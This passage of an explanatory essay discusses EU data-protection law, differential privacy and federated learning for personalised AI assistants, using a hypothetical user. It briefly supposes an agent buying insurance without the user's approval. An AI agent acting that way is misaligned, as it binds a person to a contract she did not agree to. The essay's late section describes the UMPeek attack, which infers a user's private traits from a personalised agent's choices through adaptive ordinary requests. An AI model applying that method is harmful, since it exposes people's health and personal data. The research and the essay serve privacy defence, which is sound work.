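Buying insurance has a legal effect, because it binds Nora to a contract. If an agent picks the policy and pays without asking her, the purchase is hard to describe as a suggestion. The company could argue that the automated choice is necessary for its contract with her, because she asked for it, or that she explicitly consented. If the agent uses her diabetes to choose between policies, the contract argument isn't enough, because Article 22(4) normally requires her explicit consent to the use of her health data. Article 22 may also apply separately to the insurer's own decision to accept her or raise her premium.

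The obvious safeguard is to ask Nora before buying. The CNIL and CIANum warn that a purely formal approval doesn't take a decision outside Article 22, and cite SCHUFA for the principle that human intervention must be real and must influence the outcome. That principle comes more directly from the data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines on profiling than from SCHUFA, which was about reliance on a score, but it is still a sensible test. Nora would have a real choice if the assistant showed her the price, the main exclusions and two alternatives, but hardly if it showed her only a policy number and a "Confirm" button.

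### What explanation she can demand

For decisions under Article 22, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles Nora to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court explained this phrase in February 2025 in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would meet this requirement. The Court suggested that a company might show how far different data would have changed the result.

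If the assistant's job filter counts as a decision, a factorised model can supply that kind of explanation. Suppose the filter hides any job that scores below zero, and Nora's weights are 0.9 for security and 0.5 for pay. A job that is one unit less secure and one unit better paid than average scores −0.9 + 0.5 = −0.4, so she doesn't see it. The company could tell her, "We hid this job because we estimated that you value security more than pay. If we had estimated that you value them equally, you would have seen it." The purpose of this explanation is to let her dispute the estimate if it is wrong.

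An adapter has no individual weights that the company can cite to explain a result. The company can instead run the filter again with the adapter off, or with one fact about Nora changed, and report which jobs appear. It should not rely only on the language model's own explanation for leaving a job out. The model can always generate a plausible reason, but that reason may have little to do with the principles the system actually applied, which the judgment requires the company to provide.

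The credit company in the Austrian case also relied on trade secrets, but the Court didn't accept them as a general excuse. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

Nora can't normally demand this kind of explanation for the recipe, but she can still ask for the notes the assistant used. If they said "has diabetes" next to a recipe for fruit juice, they would explain much of the assistant's response.

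### What the French note recommends for memory

An agent that buys insurance needs to carry information from one task to the next. The CNIL and CIANum distinguish an agent's context, which the system deletes when the task ends, from its memory, which persists. Each agent in a larger system can have both, and several agents may also share a memory. Records of Nora's diabetes could therefore end up in an insurance agent's memory, a recipe agent's memory and a shared one, with different dates and wording. Correcting one record leaves the others wrong, and she may not know which company to ask.

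The note proposes several remedies:

- Each agent would have its own memory, with no automatic access to the others'.
- Memories would have a limited size, and their contents would expire or give way to newer information.
- The system would compare its agents' memories to catch contradictions.
- Users would see which data, agents and outside services each task had involved, and in what order.

Separate memories would help Nora most, because the agent that books her swimming lessons doesn't need the data the insurance agent holds. But checking the memories for contradictions requires a component that can read all of them, which partly undoes the separation. A record of the data used in each task would help her trace information about her diabetes through the system, but the record would also contain that information, so it needs its own expiry date.

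Expiry dates also suit some facts better than others. A note about a cough should expire after a few weeks, but diabetes is usually lifelong, and if that note expired every three months, the assistant would give worse dietary advice. A company could let style preferences and temporary conditions expire automatically, and occasionally ask Nora whether to keep the lasting facts.

The note isn't binding. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright describes it as preliminary reflections, and the CNIL and CIANum suggest that the EDPB issue recommendations for companies that develop or use agents.

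### The Council of Europe's guidelines

The Council of Europe, a 46-member organisation separate from the EU, administers Convention 108, a data protection treaty from 1981. A committee of the treaty's members has drafted guidelines on the same problems in systems built from large language models. The *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026), dated 12 May, warn that people may be unable to use their rights if a system leaves no accessible traces of what it did with their data, or has no interface for using those rights.

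*Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (Rijo, 2026) describes a more detailed revised draft, dated 26 August. The draft identifies memory features that keep conversations indefinitely as a risk, and recommends that companies keep an inventory of every model, tool, memory store and data flow. A company would need such an inventory to carry out Nora's deletion request. According to the draft, a system may process personal data in an intermediate step even if none appear in the question or the answer. The draft also recommends that a human with real authority to stop an agent review any significant or irreversible action before the agent takes it.

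Rijo expected the committee to adopt the guidelines at its November plenary. But the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2026) on the June meeting listed them for "further discussions" at that plenary, scheduled for 18 to 20 November, and said the committee planned to adopt a different set, on neuroscience. By early December, the committee did not appear to have announced the adoption of the guidelines on language models. Adoption would not give Nora any new rights, because the August draft only interprets the existing treaty.

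## Learning from users without exposing their data

A company has less to delete or explain if its shared model never depended much on Nora's data in the first place. Differential privacy guarantees this by adding randomness to a learning procedure and limiting how far one person's data can change the odds of any result. If $D$ and $D'$ are two datasets that differ only in Nora's record, and $M$ is the procedure, then for every set of possible outputs $S$

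$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) gives stronger protection. The number $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure, and the examples below set it to zero. Suppose someone thinks Nora's record is equally likely to contain either of two things. After seeing the output, they can be at most 73% sure which one it contains if $\varepsilon = 1$, and at most 99.3% sure if $\varepsilon = 5$. The meaning of $\varepsilon$ also depends on whether the "record" is a single comparison or everything Nora has contributed.

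### What noise does to 15 comparisons

The simplest method is randomised response, in which Nora's phone sometimes reports the opposite of what she chose. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) gives the probability of a true report as

$$\alpha = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$$

At $\varepsilon = 1$, the phone tells the truth 73% of the time, so the company can't be certain of any single choice.

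If Nora picks answer A with probability $p$, the company receives a report of A with probability $(1-\alpha) + (2\alpha-1)p$. When a small change in her tastes shifts $p$, the probability of a reported A shifts by only $2\alpha - 1$ times as much. Fisher information scales with the square of that shift, so a near-even choice keeps a fraction $(2\alpha-1)^2$ of its information. At $\varepsilon = 1$, that fraction is $0.46^2$, or 21%, so 15 such comparisons provide about as much information as three without the added noise.

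Even this protects each choice only individually. Under basic composition, the simplest rule for combining guarantees, the epsilons add up, so 15 reports at $\varepsilon = 1$ give a total of 15. Since $e^{15}$ is over three million, Nora's record as a whole has almost no guaranteed protection. If $\varepsilon = 1$ must cover all 15 choices, each gets only $\varepsilon = 1/15$. The last column of the table assumes five features with three one-unit comparisons each and no prior.

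| Protection | True reports | Information kept | What 15 comparisons are worth | Standard error of each weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 15 | 1.15 |
| $\varepsilon = 1$ for each comparison | 73.1% | 21% | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| $\varepsilon = 1$ for all 15 | 51.7% | 0.11% | 0.017 | 35 |

In the last row, Nora's whole record is worth a sixtieth of one comparison. Answering more questions would make it worth even less. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) shows that when each person's choices share a fixed budget in this way, the error grows with the square root of the number of choices per person. If Nora made 60 comparisons, they would together be worth a quarter as much as her 15.

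Summarising a user's choices before adding noise can preserve more information than adding noise to each choice. Suppose all 15 comparisons are about length and Nora always picks the shorter answer. If the phone randomises every choice under a total of $\varepsilon = 1$, the majority of its reports favours short answers only 55% of the time. If it works out her majority choice first and randomises only that, the report is right 73% of the time. Zhang, Lei and colleagues propose a method that also summarises before adding noise. It averages the training updates from each person's choices, removes outliers and adds noise to the result, so extra choices reduce the error.

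But no mechanism can give both Nora and somebody with the opposite taste the right length more than 73% of the time. If it gives each of them the right length with probability $p$, Nora gets short answers with probability $p$ and the other person gets them with probability $1-p$. Differential privacy then requires $p \le e(1-p)$, which caps $p$ at 0.73, even if each has made a million choices.

Noise added to protect privacy distorts a pooled result far less than it distorts one person's data. Suppose 10,000 people each report whether they prefer short answers, and about half do. Without noise, the estimated share has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. Randomising every report at $\varepsilon = 1$ raises that to 1.1 points. If a trusted server instead counts the true answers and adds noise once, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.014 points. *On the Exponential Convergence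 for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* (2024) also concludes that protecting privacy does not worsen the results when the dataset is large enough.

All these methods protect only which answer a person chose. Zhang, Lei and colleagues treat the prompts as public because they come from existing datasets. Nora writes her own prompts, and her question about insulin reveals more about her than which of two answers she prefers.

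### Hiding Nora's data from everyone but Nora

The 73% limit applies because ordinary differential privacy restricts every output, including the answers only Nora sees. She gains nothing from an assistant that hides her own tastes from her. Kearns, Pai and colleagues (2012), in *Mechanism Design in Large Games*, met the same difficulty with a system that recommends an action to each player in a game. A good recommendation has to depend on the player's own interests, so it can't also conceal them. They introduced joint differential privacy, which applies the limit only to what everybody else receives:

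$$\Pr[M_{-u}(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M_{-u}(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Here $D$ and $D'$ differ only in user $u$'s data, and $M_{-u}$ stands for the outputs sent to all other users. The guarantee holds even if those users pool their outputs, and it does not limit what user $u$ receives.

The usual way to achieve this is the billboard model. A server uses differential privacy to compute something from everyone's data and publishes it, as if on a billboard. Each person then combines the published result with their own exact data. This suits factorised rewards, because the shared features can go on the billboard while Nora's user weights stay with her. The version by Snedeker, Zhou and Bassily (2025), in *Private Model Personalization Revisited*, works as follows:

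1. The server sends the current shared features to every user's device.
2. Each device fits its user's weights and calculates how the features should change to suit that user better.
3. The server limits the size of each proposed change, averages them all and adds noise to the average.
4. After several rounds, each device fits its user's final weights to exact data and keeps them.

Jain, Rush and colleagues (2021), in *Differentially Private Model Personalization*, had earlier analysed this split for linear regression, where each example carries a numerical score instead of a choice. With $n$ users who each have $m$ examples, an embedding of $d$ numbers and $k$ shared features, they showed that the average error is at most about

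$$\frac{d^3k^5}{\varepsilon^2 n^2} + \sigma^2\,\frac{k}{m}$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. The first term is the cost of privacy, and it falls with the square of the number of users. The second comes from fitting each person's weights to a few examples with noise variance $\sigma^2$. It doesn't contain $\varepsilon$, so privacy adds nothing to the error that comes from Nora's own small dataset.

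The theorem also requires roughly $k^2$ examples from each person. Five features would require 25, so Nora's 15 would be too few, but they would be enough for three features. The number of users is a bigger obstacle. With a 4,096-number embedding like LoRe's, five features and $\varepsilon = 1$, the first term falls below 1 only at about 15 million users, which a large consumer assistant has but a small company doesn't. Snedeker and colleagues reduced the privacy term by a factor of about $dk$ in typical conditions, which would lower the number of users needed to roughly 100,000. These figures are rough because the bounds leave out constants and real preferences may not fit a linear model.

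Jain and colleagues also ran a simulation with 50,000 users, ten examples per user, 50 dimensions and two shared features. At $\varepsilon \approx 5$, their method was nearly as accurate as training without privacy, while a single private model for all users remained very inaccurate. This is encouraging for tiny datasets, but $\varepsilon = 5$ is a weak guarantee, and the synthetic data had exactly the structure the method assumes.

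Privacy protection probably reduces accuracy most for unusual tastes. A taste that few users share has little effect on the average, so noise easily hides it. The error bound in the 2025 analysis is divided by the fourth power of a number measuring how much users' weights vary along the least common direction of taste. If that number halves, the bound becomes 16 times as large.

A billboard can also make results less accurate than they need to be. Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy in Metalearning and Multitask Learning*, consider users who each need one average from a long list. If 1,000 users each need one of 100,000 averages, a billboard must give usable estimates for practically the whole list, because it can't depend on who needs which average. A server that sends each user only their own average needs much less noise, which makes the squared error due to privacy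 about 100 times smaller. But the billboard has an advantage for newcomers such as Nora. Aliakbarpour and colleagues prove that if a private billboard works for the users who contributed, it also works for similar people who arrive later.

None of these guarantees by itself hides Nora's data from the company. Joint differential privacy limits what other users can learn, and the basic theory assumes a trusted server that sees all the data. A low $\varepsilon$ would help the company argue that its shared model is anonymous, but whether the company can see Nora's data depends on where the computation happens.

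| Design | What the company can see | What can still reveal Nora's data |
|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | Model updates from her phone, or only their total | Updates that show which answer she chose |
| Profile on her phone, model in the cloud | Her prompts and the cloud model's drafts | The prompts themselves, and her replies |
| Encrypted memory in protected cloud hardware | By design, no readable content | Hardware flaws, or a compromised phone |

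### Federated learning

In federated learning, each device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the updated parameters to a server, which averages them. *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to personalised reward models. In one test, 40 simulated users formed four equal groups that preferred elementary or PhD-level answers, with or without humour. The averaged model predicted their choices no better than chance because the opposing preferences cancelled out. After ten training steps on each user's own data, its accuracy reached 93.5%, while a model first trained on pooled data reached 52.2% after the same ten steps.

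Kim and colleagues explain that training on each user's data teaches the model to notice how two answers differ, and that users disagree only about which side of the difference they prefer. Averaging across users keeps the shared ability to notice differences while the conflicting preferences cancel out. This produces much the same split as a factorised reward model, although nobody designed it that way.

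Federated training works less well when some groups of users outnumber others. When the two groups that liked elementary answers had 15 members each and the other two had five, accuracy after ten steps was only 61.8%. Choosing users evenly from the four groups during training raised it to 92.4%. FedGD can balance the groups this way without knowing them in advance, because it assigns each device to whichever of several trial models fits its data best. Doubling the length of ordinary federated training also raised accuracy, to 90.6%, so unequal groups mainly slowed learning down.

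The gains were much smaller with real people. For 34 annotators who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, FedGD reached 64.4% accuracy, ordinary federated training 63.0% and training on each person's data alone 54.6%. The difference between the first two is small, given that this was a single run and accuracy varied by about seven points from person to person. The annotators also had about 4,250 comparisons each on average, nearly 300 times as many as Nora. Validating each person's model alone took 50 comparisons, more than three times her whole record. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) identifies the scarcity of data on each device as a basic difficulty, because each device's data covers only a small part of the range of human preferences.

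Federated learning keeps the comparisons on the phone, but the updates can give them away. If the phone trains a linear reward model on one comparison, the weights change by

$$\eta\,(1-p)\,d$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $p$ is the predicted probability of Nora's choice and $d$ is the chosen answer's features minus the rejected one's. A server that knows the two answers can read her choice from the direction of the change. Updates from a large model trained on many comparisons are harder to interpret, but they still depend on her data. FedGD's server also has to know which group each user belongs to, and that is itself an inference about the user's tastes.

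Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that gives the server only the total of many updates, prevents the simplest attack. It offers little protection if the total covers few people, and FedGD uses five users per round. Noise is still necessary because even a total can reveal an unusual contribution. Slides from a Google presentation that USENIX published in 2026 describe a related approach, in which protected server hardware processes people's data and releases only statistics that meet set conditions for anonymity. Such hardware can add noise once to the total, which reduces accuracy much less than adding it on every phone.

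Sending scores instead of parameters can still reveal the parameters. In *Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (2026), the comparisons and reward models stay on the devices, and the server sends answers to a suitable device for scoring. If Nora's phone scored answers with five user weights, a server that knew the shared features could calculate those weights exactly from her scores for five well-chosen answers.

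### Keeping the profile on the phone

Nora's phone can store her user weights, since they are only five numbers. The company could send it ten candidate answers with their feature scores, and the phone could use her weights to pick the best one to show her. The server would have to generate ten times as much text, and Nora's reply would still reveal something to the company, because the phone would have to identify which answer she was replying to.

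*Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* (2026) describes a system where a cloud model drafts text and a model on the user's device revises it using a private profile. To test what the cloud provider could learn, the researchers asked a language model to infer personal attributes from what the provider would see in 200 examples. When the provider could see the full profile, the inferences were right every time. Keeping the profile on the device reduced what could be inferred, but the query alone still revealed a meaningful amount. The paper advises people who worry about revealing those attributes to avoid cloud models altogether.

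Running the whole assistant on the phone closes that gap but requires a smaller model. The phone then becomes attackers' main target, because anyone who can unlock it or install malicious software on it can read the profile.

### Google's plan for a private cloud memory

Google's Private AI Compute aims to give a large cloud model the privacy of processing on a phone. It runs Gemini models in isolated hardware, and according to Google's announcement of *Private AI Compute*, personal data is accessible to no one else, "not even Google". Until now it has erased everything at the end of each task, but in September 2026, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a memory that would persist between tasks and work across a user's devices.

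*Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a design in which Google would store each user's memory in encrypted form, and only the user's devices would hold the keys. When the assistant needs the memory, a device opens an encrypted channel to an enclave, a sealed-off part of a server. The enclave decrypts the memory, answers the request, saves anything new and re-encrypts the memory. Before sending data, the device checks that the server is running software listed in a tamper-proof public record. Google has published the results of an independent audit. The company presents uses such as resuming a conversation on another device as possibilities, not current features.

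If the design works as described, Google's staff can't read Nora's note about diabetes, and a buyer of the company's servers would get only encrypted data. This guarantee depends on the hardware and software having no serious flaws. According to The Hacker News (2025), the security firm NCC Group assessed the original system in 2025 and found that timing differences could identify users under certain conditions. Google rated the risk low because traffic from many users would make these differences hard to pick out.

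Apple's comparable system, Private Cloud Compute, still keeps nothing between requests. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists this as a core requirement and says that Apple doesn't rely on protected hardware alone to stop attacks that exploit indirect signals such as timing. If an enclave has persistent memory, a successful attack could expose years of notes instead of one request.

### What an agent's choices reveal

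Encryption can't hide what an assistant does with the information. Joint differential privacy doesn't help either, because it assumes that only Nora sees her own outputs and so leaves them unprotected. But other people see those outputs when an agent writes to her colleagues or books things for her.

*Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents UMPeek, an attack that exploits this. The attacker is someone the agent is supposed to deal with, such as a colleague, and makes only ordinary requests. Suppose a colleague asks Nora's agent to suggest a café without mentioning food, and it picks one known for sugar-free cakes. The colleague then asks it to choose snacks for a meeting, again leaving the food open. If it avoids sugar again, the café's location is no longer a likely explanation for the first choice. UMPeek accepts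 a guess about the user only if the agent's choices support it and none contradicts it. The two choices would show that Nora probably avoids sugar, but not whether the reason is diabetes or a diet.

Li and colleagues scored each attack on a scale that rewards both finding true facts and avoiding false ones, where 1 is perfect. With up to 16 follow-up requests, UMPeek scored 0.62, while the best of seven other attacks scored 0.10. Several of those attacks look for stored text, which the test made inaccessible, so the gap partly reflects which attacks were chosen for comparison. Comparing two versions of UMPeek is more informative. On a balanced subset of the tests, it scored 0.65 when it chose each request based on earlier answers and 0.28 when it sent about the same number of requests in a fixed order.

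UMPeek also worked on commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0. With three requests in total, it scored 0.50 on average, against 0.18 for the best alternative. The users were invented, and the researchers tested each service only on facts they had confirmed it stored, so the score doesn't show how much a stranger could learn about a typical person. They tested 20 facts per service, which leaves the result for Google's too uncertain to show that UMPeek beat the other attacks there.

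Defences that altered individual responses left much of the information recoverable. Stricter controls that tracked the whole series of requests worked better but made the agent less useful. The simplest protection for Nora is to withhold her health notes from an agent while it deals with colleagues, but the agent might then order her a lunch she shouldn't eat.

### Whether the provider is still a controller

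If Nora's profile never leaves her phone, the company may argue that the GDPR no longer applies to it. The household exemption in Article 2(2)(c) excludes processing by a natural person in the course of a purely personal or household activity. Nora therefore doesn't need a legal ground to keep notes about her sister's divorce on her phone for her own use. The exemption would not cover her if she taught swimming for a living and had the assistant record her pupils' injuries.

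A company can't claim the exemption for itself, because it isn't a natural person. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) addressed a similar question in its guidelines on connected cars, which can also process personal data locally. In the final version, the EDPB accepts that the exemption covers some of what people do with data inside their own cars, according to McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Connected Vehicles following Public Consultation*. But it considers that manufacturers and developers still have their own obligations, according to Houthoff's *Privacy & Data Protection*.

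A company that decides why and how to process personal data can be the controller of that data without ever seeing it. In a 2018 case (C-25/17), Jehovah's Witnesses had taken notes while preaching from door to door. The Court of Justice held that their religious community could be a controller jointly with them, even without access to the notes, because it organised, coordinated and encouraged the preaching. The Court also refused to apply the household exemption, because the preaching extended beyond the members' private lives.

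At one extreme, Nora downloads a model, runs it on her own laptop and chooses what it stores. The developer receives nothing and takes no further part in the processing, so it is probably not a controller of her notes. At the other extreme, a company runs a memory feature, sets the rules for what it extracts from her conversations, changes those rules through software updates and collects model updates for training. The company is clearly a controller for the data it collects, and a regulator could make a good argument from the 2018 judgment that it is also a controller for the notes on her phone.

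Google's planned memory is closer to the second case. A regulator would probably treat Google as a controller, even if Google argued that encrypted data it can't read are not personal data in its hands. Google would store the data for identified account holders, and its own software would decrypt them on its own servers for a purpose Google had chosen. As a controller, Google would still have to follow the rules on legal grounds and health data for the memory, though the regulator would probably give it credit for strong security.

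Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, a separate law, requires consent to store information on a user's device or read it from there. The rule covers any "terminal equipment", which the EDPB (2026) interprets to include connected cars as well as computers and smartphones. According to JD Supra, there is an exception for access that is strictly necessary to provide a service the user has explicitly requested. If Nora has turned on personalised answers, the exception should let the company read the brevity weight stored on her phone to shorten an answer. The exception is unlikely to cover sending a model update from her phone to improve answers for other people, so the company would have to ask her first.
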